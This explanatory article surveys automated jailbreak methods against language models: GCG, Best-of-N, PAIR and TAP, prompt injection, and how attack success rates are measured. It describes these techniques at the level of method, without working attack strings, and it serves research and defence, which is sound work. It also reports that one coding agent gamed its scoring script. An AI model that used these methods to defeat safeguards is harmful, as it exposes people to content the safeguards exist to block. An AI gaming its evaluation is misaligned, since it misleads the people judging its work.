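# Jailbreak attacks built with the help of language models, compared with attacks that perturb the input

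## What a jailbreak is and how the two kinds of attack differ

A jailbreak is an input that gets around a language model's safeguards and makes it produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from enormous collections of text, and they can reproduce or work out information that their developers do not want every user to have. According to the second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), three leading developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through their own testing that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

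Researchers build jailbreaks automatically in two main ways. An input-perturbation attack uses search to change characters or tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), without regard to what the text means. In a co-constructed attack, a language model writes the text using the target model's replies. In the narrow sense of "co-constructed", the model that writes the text is the target itself or a copy of it. The dates only partly support the view that the field has moved from perturbation to co-construction.

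### Refusal training and the safeguards around it

Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests late in training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual order of training in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token across a huge quantity of internet text, then applies supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller set of good answers. Next, people compare alternative replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model that scores answers. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. If the sample answers and the scores favour declining harmful requests, the model learns to decline them. The ability to fulfil those requests can remain after this training, and NIST warns that attackers may recover it.

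A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so developers also check whether models refuse harmless requests. OpenAI, for example, judges its GPT-6 Astra model both on this and on how safely it responds to unsafe requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, about one request in twelve, but some of those replies may have contained nothing useful to an attacker.

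Other safeguards operate outside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those that look dangerous. The company set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that what a minor jailbreak can reach still falls short of the behaviour it most wants to prevent. Anthropic also analyses past use for patterns of misuse, and a later post adds access controls to its safeguards. Combining safeguards helps most when they fail on different inputs, but NIST cautions that a detection system may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors.

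Anthropic uses "jailbreak" for any unusual prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, including classifiers. Many laboratory experiments test models without classifiers, so a successful attack in them defeats only refusal training. Anthropic also distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across most requests in a domain. It considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

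### Red teaming and prompt injection

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent in order to find and repair its weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates two purposes of red teaming. Sometimes a red team wants to show that a weakness exists, and one working example is enough. Increasingly, teams want a number for comparing systems or attacks, which demands much more of the experiment. Finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something because, as NIST notes, evaluations may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do. Developers can also use the results in training. In self-play, they train an attacker model and a defender model against each other so that both improve.

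Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two terms. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST classifies hiding instructions in a web page as indirect prompt injection. The attacker in that case is a third party and the user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. An injected instruction can also request something the model would normally do, such as forwarding an email, which is harmful only because the attacker requested it.

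Writers still use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. An earlier edition of NIST's catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison called a misclassification. Willison (2024) later complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The 2025 edition places jailbreaks in a broader class of "direct prompting attacks", but it still describes an attacker injecting a jailbreak.

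### Three questions that separate the attacks

An automated attack has up to three parts: the model under attack (the target model), an attacker, and a judge. The attacker, which may be a search algorithm or a language model (an attacker model), turns a harmful request into the text that the target receives. The judge, either a model or a person, scores the target's reply as a success or a failure.

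| Question | Input-perturbation attack | Co-constructed attack |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Characters or tokens | Meaning: wording, framing or the course of a conversation |
| Who writes the text? | A search algorithm | A language model |
| What feedback guides it? | Gradients or scores, sometimes only success or failure | The target's replies, usually with a judge's score |

Token search often produces strings that no person would write. Perplexity filters flag text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that they catch these strings easily. A co-constructed attack usually reads as ordinary prose, so the same filters are less likely to detect it.

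The two kinds of attack differ in how the attack text is produced. In attacks that perturb the input, a search algorithm proposes candidate strings, keeps those that do best and repeats; Greedy Coordinate Gradient is the best-known example. In attacks built with the help of language models, an attacker model works from written instructions. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that these instructions typically contain examples selected by humans.

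The feedback an attacker can use depends on their access to the target model. With white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients, the attacker can compute a gradient that estimates how much each possible change to the input would move the target towards the wanted reply. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and collect outputs. Some services return probabilities along with the text, which gives a search algorithm a score to maximize. A text reply carries more information than a score, since it may show which part of the request led to a refusal. An attacker model can use that text directly, but a search algorithm needs it converted into a number first. Gradient attacks can still work on closed models through transfer, which is when an attack built on one model succeeds on another.

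Some methods mix features of both kinds of attack. Hagendorff and colleagues mention language models trained by researchers to write suffixes, which are strings appended to a request. A model writes these attacks, but they work through their tokens rather than their meaning. NIST lists searches restricted to low-perplexity text. Random character changes need no gradient. An experiment that compares a gradient search with a conversational attacker therefore varies the content, the author and the feedback together, so a difference in success does not by itself show which of them mattered.

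### Degrees of co-construction

"Co-constructed" is a descriptive label. Papers mostly use "LLM-based attack" (LLM stands for large language model) or "automated red teaming", though the second term often also covers token search. The label is useful because model-written attacks differ in how much the target contributes.

At the lowest degree of co-construction, a language model writes the attack without any feedback from the target. It may rephrase a request once or produce thousands of test questions in advance. Such an attack is static, meaning it is fixed before it is sent to the target, and it is co-constructed only in a loose sense.

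In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompt after seeing the target's replies. In experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, the attacker model's context grows at each step to include its earlier attempts, the target's responses and the judge's comments. The target, however, may have no record of the exchange. Hagendorff and colleagues observe that in PAIR, a widely used adaptive method, the target receives each revised prompt as if it were the first.

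A conversation removes that limit. Hagendorff and colleagues ran ten-turn dialogues in which the target received the whole history at every turn. A language model generates each reply from everything in its context, including its own earlier replies, so the target's replies become part of the attack. A mild answer in the third turn, for example, is part of the input that shapes the eighth.

In a self-attack, the attacker and target are the same model. The term describes which model writes the attack, so a self-attack can use any of the arrangements above. Hagendorff and colleagues tested four attackers against nine targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both groups, so their study includes a self-attack as well as many pairings of different models. Panfilov and colleagues also used some models in both roles, but they first removed the attackers' refusal training, which made each of those attackers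 an altered copy of its target. They study the capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target as measured by benchmark scores, which is zero in a true self-attack.

### Attack success rates and repeated tries

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a reply scored as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading because the rate counts goals reached, not attacks that worked. A request that is refused nineteen times and answered on the twentieth try can count as a success. ASR@N makes these repeated tries explicit by allowing the attacker up to N tries per request and counting the best one.

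If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 5% chance per try and 25 tries, the most that Panfilov and colleagues allowed, all 25 fail with probability 0.95^25, or about 0.28, so the attack succeeds about 72% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues give a more extreme example, where a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. They took the number 392 from a published comparison that allowed one method 392 replies per request and scored its rival on only one reply.

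This arithmetic assumes that tries are independent, which is doubtful. Tries may be copies of each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a hundred tries in one part of their experiment amounted to one try repeated, because the input never varied and they had switched off the randomness in the target's choice of words. Tries may also build on each other. An adaptive attacker reads the first reply before writing the second prompt, so its chances of success can rise with later tries, or it can stay stuck on an idea that does not work.

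ASR@25 also depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests, even when the tries on any one request are independent. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but ASR@25 is now about 46% instead of 72%. If one request in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 5% however many tries the attacker makes.

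Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this spread into a formula. They assume independent tries within each request and let the chance of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N the result is approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

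where C is a constant and α is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. A small α means slow growth. Two attacks can therefore change places as the number of tries rises. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that altered the surface of the text did worse than a rival on a single try and had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking at N = 1 may say little about an attacker who can automate thousands of tries.

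The judge also makes errors. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that both fail half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each can report failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their replies. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of replies judged. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and does so independently, it will report at least one false success among 25 harmless replies about 22% of the time.

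Success rates also depend on which requests are included and how the results are combined. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a well-known test set and found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy in question. Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of their 70 requests drew the highest harm score in at least one pairing of attacker and target. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, the figure was 2.86%.

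### The order of events

The two kinds of attack overlap in time, so the field did not simply move from scrambled text to machine-written prose. Token search has older roots, as NIST traces some optimisation attacks on chatbots to methods for fooling text classifiers, such as HotFlip, which dates from 2018. But Perez and colleagues had a language model write test questions for another model in 2022, a year before Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient. PAIR appeared as a preprint later in 2023. Hagendorff and colleagues also put model-written requests first in their overview and treat optimised suffixes as a later refinement.

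Token search has also persisted. NIST's 2025 catalogue lists it alongside model-based red teaming, and Feng and colleagues were still measuring surface-level attacks in 2026. The two lines of work overlap for most of their history.

The clearer change is that model-written attacks need less preparation. Hagendorff and colleagues used unmodified reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. They gave each model a single set of instructions and let it plan and hold the conversation without further supervision. However, the models mostly used persuasive strategies that the researchers had listed in the instructions.

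## Optimisation experiments: attacks that alter the input text

Researchers were using search to alter text years before chatbots were trained to refuse requests. Their first targets were classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a neural network that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. Changing a single letter in a story about a South African township switched the network's label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", at 95%. When the algorithm could change up to a tenth of a story's characters, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of stories. Human readers' median accuracy at the same task fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

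Swapping whole words proved harder, because a new word often changes what the sentence means. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only close synonyms with the same part of speech, they could fool the classifier on just 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-level attack that needs no access to the model's internals. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT, a widely used language model. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning, so the classifier may have been right to change its verdict.

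This objection mostly doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because the search can leave the harmful request unchanged and alter only the added text. The attack succeeds only if the reply answers the request. This is a separate problem, because a model can agree to help and then write about something else.

### One trigger for every input

HotFlip found a separate alteration for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of tokens that would work in front of any input. Their search starts with a filler word repeated a few times, then replaces the words one by one to make the attacker's chosen answer more likely across a batch of examples. Against a classifier of film reviews, they barred words that express an opinion, so that the search could not simply add negative ones. One word still cut the classifier's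 accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, three unrelated words cut it to 29.1%, and ten cut it to 13%.

Some triggers worked because the classifiers had learned shortcuts from their training data. In a task where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single negation word made one model label 99.43% of valid inferences as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues showed that such words match known biases in the dataset.

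They also found a trigger that made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text after harmless user input. This was close to a jailbreak, but GPT-2 had no refusal training to overcome. Chat models had such training, and several teams had failed to break them reliably by automatic search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) then took up the problem in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

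### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method Zou and colleagues proposed, leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix, which was 20 tokens long in their experiments. It searches for a suffix that raises the probability that the reply opens with a chosen sentence agreeing to the request. A reply that opens this way will probably go on to comply, because a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it. The harmfulness of the reply would be hard to optimise directly, since a request has many possible harmful answers and the model must write one out before anyone can score it.

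Write the chosen opening as tokens y₁ to y_H and the suffix as s. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability:

L(s) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | request, s) = −Σ log p(y_i | request, s, y₁, …, y_(i−1)).

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum. If an opening has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole opening is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin that way. Zou and colleagues had the opening restate the request, because a suffix optimised only for a first word of agreement might produce that word by changing the subject.

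An attacker can use gradients to estimate how every possible token replacement would affect a suffix, with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Testing each replacement directly and keeping the best would mean running the model about 640,000 times to make one change, for a suffix with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. HotFlip had already used gradients to avoid this computation.

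However, the estimate is crude. A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current suffix, which is reliable only for small changes. Tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, since no text lies halfway between "table" and "river". Each swap is therefore a jump, and the actual loss may differ greatly from the linear estimate.

As a toy example of the effect, suppose an experimenter wants to add one neutral word to a glowing film review so that a classifier labels it "negative". The vocabulary has five words, and the classifier represents each as a single number x. The exact loss is 0.5 + (x − 1)²/2. The current word is "the", at x = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −1, so the gradient estimate of the loss for any other word is 1 − x.

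| Added word | x | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37% |
| table | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 61% |
| lamp | 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.63 | 54% |
| river | 2.5 | −1.50 | 1.63 | 20% |
| window | −1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 8% |

The gradient ranks "river" first, with an estimated loss of −1.5. This is impossible, because it would require a probability above 100%, and "river" actually increases the loss. But the gradient correctly ranks "window" last. If the experimenter calculates the exact loss only for the three words with the lowest estimates, they find the best choice, "table", without having to test "window". The saving is trivial with five words, but it determines whether a search over 640,000 swaps is feasible.

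At each step, GCG shortlists the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 candidate swaps. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. The original experiments ran for 500 steps, or 256,000 exact evaluations, which is fewer than a single step would need if it tested every possible replacement at every position. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs mainly in choosing one position first and testing replacements only there.

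GCG optimises a universal suffix by summing the losses for several requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on those already included.

The small difference between GCG and AutoPrompt mattered a good deal on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the more resistant of the two models that Zou and colleagues attacked. They used each method to build one suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, both methods succeeded on 98% of the new requests. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%. Oddly, GCG succeeded on only 56% on Llama 2 when it built a separate suffix for each request. Perhaps optimising over many requests kept the search from settling on a suffix that made the model begin its answer as intended but not go on to comply.

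### How GCG fared on later models

Those results date from 2023 and are for models with 7 billion parameters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG on three newer open models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The success rate was 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On coding requests, the success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was higher, at 12.3%.

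Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the attack better, but the three models they compared come from three developers and differ in much more than size. They also tested only 100 candidates a step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the number in the original work, and a large model may just need a longer search.

The measured success rate also depends heavily on the scoring rule. Many GCG studies count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B had a 93.3% success rate under that rule, about 31 points higher than when GPT-4o judged the replies.

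Part of that gap may come from replies that agree to a request and then go off topic. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a universal suffix got two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, to agree, but they then wrote about Marvel characters or fitness. Their average harmfulness on the requests used to build the suffix was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same procedure produced an average of about 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B.

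Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, call this target string overfitting and explain it by splitting the chance of success in two. Leaving aside the rare cases where a reply opens with a refusal and helps anyway, the chance is roughly

P(success) ≈ P(agreeing opening) × P(harmful answer, given that opening).

GCG directly optimises only the first factor. If a suffix raises the first factor to 90% while the second is 10%, the attack succeeds 9% of the time, even though its loss is very low. Wang and colleagues note that many GCG-type methods succeed less than 50% of the time on Llama 2 when the requests come from HarmBench, a standard test set. The 84% in the original paper does not conflict with this, because it came from different requests and a different way of judging replies.

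### Best-of-N: random changes and many tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses no gradients and needs only black-box access to the target. The method makes random character-level changes to a request, such as altered capitalisation, while keeping it readable. It then sends the result to the target and has a judge score the reply. If the attempt fails, it starts again from the original request. Because each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, this is, strictly speaking, sampling rather than optimisation.

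The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every reply that the judge flagged. Partial answers counted as successes if they contained relevant information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. The attack success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and 78% with 10,000. For GPT-4o, it was 50% with 100 versions, which cost about $9, and 89% with 10,000. All of these models are now old, so these 2024 figures are not a guide to current systems.

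Repetition alone might explain the result, because a chatbot's replies vary even for the same request. Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending the unaltered request 500 times. On three text models, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones. The attack also kept working when they turned off the deliberate randomness in the target's choice of words, though success on Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 27.7 points. The alterations therefore matter, but the researchers found no pattern that separated successful alterations from failures.

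The successful prompts were not reliable either. When the researchers sent them again with normal randomness, they worked only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful only if it works on all k tries. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only about six chances in a million of succeeding all ten times. One success is enough for someone who wants a single answer, but the stricter measure matters more to anyone hoping to share a working prompt.

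Success grew with the number of samples in a regular way. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. Using only the first 1,000 samples, they predicted the success rate after the full run, up to 10,000 samples, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. Feng and colleagues, whose formula rests on differences in difficulty between requests, needed fewer data. From 100 tries per request they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points.

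Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in tries shrinks the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by the same factor. In Biroli's model, the factor grows with the number of tries, because very resistant requests are rarer than the beta distribution used by Feng and colleagues implies. Fitted to at most 100 alterations per request, this five-parameter model predicted the results at 10,000 alterations on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. If that is right, a power law fitted to a small test will understate the danger from an attacker who makes many tries, which would fit the low forecasts in the 2024 paper. But most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the input, which requires access to the weights. A smaller test with character changes showed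 the same pattern.

The difficulty of a jailbreak also seems to depend partly on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many samples each one took, and the rankings for different models mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The exception was a version of Llama 3 trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt harmful internal states. Its ranking correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5, and Best-of-N still succeeded on 52% of requests against this model.

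### Language models join the search

People designed the search methods used in GCG and Best-of-N. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave this design work to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Each agent received more than 30 published attack methods and a script that scored new ones within a fixed computing budget. It then repeatedly wrote an algorithm, read the score and revised the code. In one run, Claude produced 124 versions.

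The best resulting algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, while existing methods stayed below 50%. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% for the agents and at most 10% for existing methods. The figure for existing methods also rose, so the evaluation must have changed along with the algorithms, and the doubling from 40% to 80% does not measure the agents' progress.

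A second experiment tested whether the new algorithms worked outside the setting in which the agents had developed them. The agents had worked on making three small models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection, trying to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, print one fixed word. The best algorithms succeeded every time, while the strongest earlier method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning.

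Most of the agents' gains came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings, and Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. In one run, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements and began to exploit the scoring script, for instance by searching for lucky random starting points. These gains did not carry over to the held-out test. Tuning the older methods' settings also improved them considerably, so some published attacks had looked weaker than they were.

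The attacks in *Claudini* still count as input perturbation by the criteria of what writes the text and what guides it, because a search algorithm picks the tokens using gradients. The language model works on the search algorithm itself.

Hybrid attacks combine the two kinds within the attack text. *AB jailbreaking* (Ahmad, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, AB-JB, on five open models with 7 billion parameters. An attacker model first writes four rewordings of each harmful request, and a judge model discards the weaker ones. A gradient search then adds a suffix to each remaining rewording in at most 22 steps. TASO, the method of Wang and colleagues, alternates between optimising a suffix and having an attacker model revise the wording after seeing the target's failed replies. TASO uses the target's replies to write prose, as a co-constructed attack does, whereas AB-JB fixes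 its rewordings before the target sees them.

Ahmad and colleagues report success on about 93% of requests but only about 56% of rewordings. The gap is mostly due to the attack having four chances per request. The 93% does not show how much the suffixes contributed, since a reworded request might have worked without one. The results also call for caution because the same judge model selected the rewordings and scored the final replies. On one of the four test sets, the attack also succeeded on exactly 331 rewordings and 99 of 100 requests for all five targets, a strange coincidence for models from different developers. The paper describes the method as closer to a "worst-case diagnostic" for a narrow family of models than an estimate of how frontier systems behave.

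### Who can run these attacks

Gradient search suits developers who want to know how badly a model can fail, because they have the weights and can look for weaknesses that outsiders would struggle to find. A failed search is weak evidence that the model is safe. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the published methods succeeded less than 50% of the time, but a better algorithm reached 80%. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defence should at least survive attacks designed by agents.

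Outsiders attacking a closed model must either reuse attacks developed on other models or rely on the target's replies alone. Best-of-N can succeed with only the replies, but it may take thousands of garbled versions of the same request. A provider that monitors use has a good chance of noticing them, and the 2024 experiments did not measure how long an account would last before being blocked.

Anyone can compute the gradients of an open-weight model, but an attacker who has the weights may not need a suffix. They could instead remove the refusal training, as Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues did with their attacker models. A low GCG success rate on an open model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to release.

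## Model-against-model experiments: attacks written by a second model

Red teaming of language models began largely as manual work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 human-written attacks against Anthropic's early models. People can write attacks that read naturally and follow an idea through a conversation, but each attack takes them time. A second language model can also write such attacks, with only black-box access to the target.

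### The loop and its three roles

In most of these attacks, the attacker, target and judge work in a loop. A person first gives the attacker instructions that state the harmful request and describe the task. The attacker proposes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. If the score is too low, the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker's context, and the attacker writes a new prompt. The loop ends at the first success or when the budget runs out.

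If C is the attacker's context, round k consists of four steps:

P_k ~ Attacker(C_(k−1))

R_k ~ Target(P_k)

S_k = Judge(P_k, R_k)

C_k = C_(k−1) + (P_k, R_k, S_k)

The sign ~ means a model samples the text, so a second run may give a different result. No model's weights change during the loop, so the attacker improves only because its context grows. In a conversation, the target's step becomes R_k ~ Target(H_(k−1), P_k), where H is everything the two models have exchanged so far.

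A judge steers the attacker during the loop, and a judge also determines the success rate that a paper reports. If the same judge does both, the loop stops at the first reply the judge wrongly scores as a success, and that false success counts toward the reported rate. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues avoided this by scoring all replies afterwards with a judge not used in the attack. They also found that the choice of judge inside the loop made no difference to success when the attacker had many tries.

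Each round uses one query to the target, one call to the attacker and one call to the judge. Papers usually count only the queries to the target, which are also the ones a provider could notice.

### Test questions in bulk, and attackers trained to write them

The earliest of these experiments had no loop. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a model wrote questions, the target answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. The chatbot followed a written prompt about how to behave and had no refusal training. The experiment therefore measured how often ordinary-looking questions drew offensive replies, which is a broader problem than jailbreaking.

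Without feedback, the attacking model wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then tried three ways of using the classifier's scores to write questions more likely to draw such replies.

The method that took the least compute was to put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that had worked. Each question was picked with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. This method drew offensive replies more often while keeping the questions about as varied as before.

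The other two methods trained the attacker itself. Fine-tuning on the successful questions gave a similar rate of offensive replies but less varied questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for offensive replies, pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had settled on one successful question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the questions more varied but lowered the success rate. At one setting, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

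A trained attacker needs a great many replies from the target during training, but afterwards it needs only one query for each new question. This suits developers, who can query their own models without limit. Perez and colleagues point out that outsiders usually face rate limits.

The machine-written questions also exposed different failures from the human-written ones. Of the 100 noun phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

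### PAIR: revising one prompt

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR gives the attacker the target's full reply and the judge's verdict as feedback. Before each new prompt, the attacker also writes an assessment of how its last attempt could be improved. The standard setting runs 30 separate streams of three rounds each, which cut the maximum to 90 queries per request.

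The experiments used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to write attacks for 100 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded for 88% of requests on the open model Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro, 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama 2 and 0% on Claude 2. Successful attacks took 10 to 56 queries on average, depending on the target.

Those averages leave out the failures. On Claude 1, PAIR averaged 13.7 queries per success, but it succeeded on only 3 of 100 requests, and each of the other 97 could use up to 90 queries. If every failure used all 90, PAIR made about 2,900 queries for each success on Claude 1, about 120 on GPT-4 and about 22 on Vicuna.

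Chao and colleagues compare PAIR's figures with roughly 256,000 queries for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The difference is real but somewhat misleading, because the gradient search evaluates candidates on the attacker's own copy of the weights, where no provider can count them. Comparing time and money may be fairer. Against Vicuna, PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while the gradient search took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor.

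The choice of judge makes the success rates conservative. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' most often, at 88%, but it wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, which wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless replies and missed 47% of the jailbreaks.

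How much the target's replies contribute to PAIR's success is less clear than its design suggests. Most successes came on the first or second query of a stream, and more rounds brought diminishing returns. Performance fell beyond 50 rounds because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. A first query contains no feedback, so a good part of PAIR's success must come from making 30 fresh starts. Chao and colleagues ran two tests that removed other parts of the method but kept the target's replies. Success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76% without worked examples in the attacker's instructions, and to 87% without the written self-assessment.

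The choice of attacker also affected the success rate. Although GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three attackers, it did worst, succeeding against Vicuna 69% of the time, compared with 88% for Mixtral and 78% for Vicuna. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it was hard to make it follow the required output format.

### TAP: branching and pruning

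PAIR follows each line of attack to its end, however poor it looks. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, proposed TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which uses its queries more selectively. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every remaining prompt. Before these reach the target, a model called the evaluator discards any that no longer match the original request. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, and only the ten best prompts go on to the next round. This repeats for at most ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes it as beam search, a standard technique that keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at every step.

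On 50 requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 90% of the time with an average of 29 queries, and PAIR 60% of the time with about 40. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded 94% of the time with 16 queries, and PAIR 78% with 40. Claude 3 Opus was harder to jailbreak. TAP succeeded 60% of the time and PAIR 24%, but TAP needed 116 queries and PAIR 55. Both methods almost always failed against Llama 2, where TAP succeeded 4% of the time and PAIR never did.

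PAIR's 60% success rate on GPT-4 here is higher than the 48% its inventors reported. The two papers used different requests, judges and versions of GPT-4, so it is hard to compare rates between them.

Mehrotra and colleagues removed the two features one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
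| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The version without branching made 40 separate attempts per request, to give it a comparable budget, and still did far worse. This is better evidence that feedback helps than anything in the PAIR experiments. TAP uses the scores of the target's replies to decide where the next queries go, and that seems to work better than starting again from scratch. But branching also adds variety, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Off-topic prompts can fill the ten places for surviving prompts and push out the useful ones, which explains the drop without pruning.

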